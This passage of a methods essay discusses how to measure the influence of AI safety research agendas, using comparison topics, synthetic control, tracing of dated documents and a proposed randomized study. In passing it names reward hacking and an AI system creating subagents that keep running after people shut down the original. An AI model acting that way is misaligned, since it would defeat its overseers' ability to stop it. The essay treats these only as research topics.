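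Agendas also appear close together in time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes agendas by Soares and Fallenstein from 2014 and by Russell and co-authors from 2015, followed by the 2016 agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues mention another 2016 agenda by Taylor and co-authors that covers similar topics. A rise in 2017 could come from any of the four, or from the interest in AI safety that led people to write all of them.

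Agendas overlap in the problems they list, which makes it hard to find an unlisted problem for comparison. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) includes a diagram linking the problems that different agendas share. It also describes some less obvious problems that had received less attention, such as an AI system creating subagents that keep running after people shut down the original. Subagents might be a clean comparison for a listed problem such as reward hacking, but a problem so obscure probably differs from reward hacking in other ways too.

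Interpretability looks like a more suitable comparison because it was not one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda, but the agenda may still have helped it. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability contributed more to the field's growth than any other topic, so a problem could grow without being on that list. However, Roytburg and Miller write that alignment, control and interpretability "emerged" from the 2016 agenda. If they are right, a comparison with interpretability would understate the agenda's influence.

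The dates make this doubtful as a general account. Soares and Fallenstein had already called their 2014 agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and Amodei and colleagues mentioned transparency as a related topic that others were working on. The agenda may still have brought more people to both subjects. The comparison can also err in the opposite direction and overstate an agenda's effect. If an agenda draws researchers away from an unlisted problem, the comparison counts each of them twice, as a gain for the listed problem and a loss for the unlisted one.

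The third difficulty is that new models make some problems much easier to study. In the three-conference tracker, safety's share of papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. At the 2023 share, about 136 of the 8,905 papers accepted in 2024 would have been on safety, but the tracker counted 370. The difference of 234 is larger than the total of 215 safety papers it counted for the previous five years.

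Suppose a new agenda doubled the work on a problem from five papers a year to ten. If work on the problem had kept pace with the field, it would have grown from five papers to about 18 in 2024 without any agenda. To detect the agenda's five papers, an evaluator would have to know almost exactly how many papers the surge added on that problem. Subtracting the field's average growth is not accurate enough, because topics grew at very different rates, and agent foundations hardly grew.

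New AI models give people a reason to write agendas as well as to do research, so an agenda and the research that follows it can have the same cause. In medicine, lists of research priorities similarly multiply after major outbreaks, and much of the research that follows such a list is a response to the disease rather than to the list.

### A weighted blend of other topics

When no single topic makes a good comparison, an evaluator can combine several. The synthetic control method gives each unlisted topic $j$ a weight $w_j$, so that the blend matches the listed problem as closely as possible before the agenda. The same blend then serves as the counterfactual afterwards:

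$$\hat{U}_0(t) = \sum_j w_j X_j(t), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $X_j(t)$ is the number of papers on topic $j$ in year $t$.

Suppose a problem had 10, 14 and 20 papers in the three years before an agenda listed it. One unlisted topic had 8, 10 and 12 papers in those years, and another had 12, 18 and 28. Neither topic closely resembles the listed problem, but their average matches it exactly. If the two topics have 15 and 45 papers in a later year, their average predicts 30 for the listed problem. If the actual count is 36, the agenda's estimated effect that year is six papers.

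Magness and Makovi (2023), in *The Mainstreaming of Marx*, used this method to estimate how much the Russian Revolution of 1917 increased Karl Marx's academic standing. According to the IEA's *Measuring Marx*, they collected yearly mentions of about 225 other figures, from Plato to Marx's socialist contemporaries, and used software to find a blend of them that matched Marx's record before the revolution. After 1917, mentions of Marx rose well above the level of the blend, and they took the gap as the effect of the revolution.

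Francis argues in *Should We Quantify Karl Marx?* that no combination of other authors can stand in for Marx, and that mentions in books indicate fame more than intellectual influence. Magness and Makovi have published a defence. Francis's two objections would also apply to an agenda. The method assumes that a blend which matched the listed problem before the agenda would have kept matching it without the agenda, but three years of agreement between small numbers could easily be a coincidence. It also needs comparison topics that the agenda didn't affect. If the evaluator counts uses of a phrase such as "reward hacking", the comparison would measure only the spread of the wording, even with a perfect blend.

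The usual check is to repeat the calculation for each unlisted topic as if the agenda had listed it. If several of these topics also diverge from their blends, the listed topic's divergence is weak evidence that the agenda had an effect. AI safety has too few topics for this check to be convincing. Even if an agenda left 16 of the tracker's 17 subdomains untouched, the one it listed would show the largest gap by chance about one time in 17, or 6%.

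### Tracing decisions through dated documents

Tracing shows how an agenda reached people, while the other designs only estimate its total effect. It starts from particular decisions, such as a laboratory's choice of project, and uses proposals, emails and minutes to establish what people planned before they saw the agenda and what made them change their plans. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, which took a year to negotiate, would be a good case to trace.

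Dates are especially useful for ruling out influence. In a 1900 lecture, the mathematician David Hilbert presented a famous list of unsolved problems. The third asked about the volumes of certain pyramids, and according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hilbert problems*, Hilbert's student Max Dehn solved it before the lecture. Anyone counting solved problems would credit the list with Dehn's result. Hilbert may well have influenced Dehn as a teacher, but the list was published too late to have led to the solution.

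Tracing assumes that the documents record people's real reasons, and that nobody else would have influenced them in the same way a little later. Both assumptions are doubtful in AI safety, where people share many ideas in conversation and companies keep their planning documents private.

The choice of cases also affects what an evaluator can estimate. The James Lind Alliance, which brings patients and clinicians together to agree on "Top 10" lists of research priorities, commissioned 20 interviews for *More Than a Top 10*. One aim was to find examples of success and explain how the lists had influenced researchers and funders. Successful cases can show how a list reaches a funder, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, an evaluator would need a random sample of decisions from everyone working on the problem, including people who never cited the agenda.

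### A study of the next agenda

Authors of a future agenda could measure its influence by adapting an experiment from Thompson and Hanley's *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, though it is too late to do this for the agendas of 2016 and 2021. Thompson and Hanley had doctoral students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, put a random half online in January 2015, and held back the rest. The wording of later journal articles moved closer to the Wikipedia articles that went online than to those held back. Because the split was random, other developments in chemistry are unlikely to explain the difference.

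A second set, of 45 econometrics articles, attracted too few readers for Thompson and Hanley to draw conclusions from it. Anyone who tests an agenda's influence should therefore record how many people read the agenda, and should also measure more than wording.

A version for AI safety could work like this:

1. One or more groups of authors write short descriptions of 60 problems, each narrow enough for a single paper to address. They leave out anything urgent and publish it at once.
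2. Someone else sorts the problems into 30 pairs with similar numbers of earlier papers, similar recent growth and a similar dependence on new models.
3. A coin toss decides which problem in each pair goes into the agenda. The authors keep the other 30 to themselves for three years and log any conversation in which one comes up.
4. Before the coin toss, the evaluator registers an inclusion rule for every problem. The main result will be the number of papers in the second and third years by people who are neither the authors nor their colleagues. The coders do not know which problems were in the agenda.
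5. The evaluator asks every team that publishes on any of the 60 problems for dated records of how it chose the project.

The coin toss deals with all three difficulties, because rising topics, rival agendas and new models are as likely to benefit the held-back problems as the published ones. The comparison still depends on two assumptions, that the held-back problems don't leak and that the published ones don't draw people away from them. The evaluator can use the conversation log to look for leaks, and can test the second assumption by checking whether work on the held-back problems falls below its earlier level.

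Suppose that a held-back problem attracts six papers on average, and that the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of six. With 30 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is $6/\sqrt{30} \approx 1.1$ papers. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about $2.8 \times 1.1 \approx 3.1$ papers per problem, or roughly half as many again. The authors and the evaluator should agree in advance how to read the results:

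| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval lies entirely above zero | Evidence of influence |
| The interval includes zero and excludes a gain of three papers | Counts against influence of that size |
| Only the authors and their colleagues publish more on the listed problems | Counts against influence on anyone else |
| Papers use the agenda's terms more often, but no more of them meet the inclusion rules | Counts against influence on research; the agenda spread only its wording |
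| Listed problems gain about as many papers as held-back ones lose | The agenda moved work between problems without adding any |
| The interval includes both zero and a gain of three papers | Undecided |

An inconclusive result is quite likely. Myers found that even a small change in a scientist's direction takes substantial funding, and an agenda usually comes with none. Repeating the study with three more agendas of the same size would halve the standard error and so lower the smallest gain the evaluator could reliably detect to about 1.5 papers per problem.
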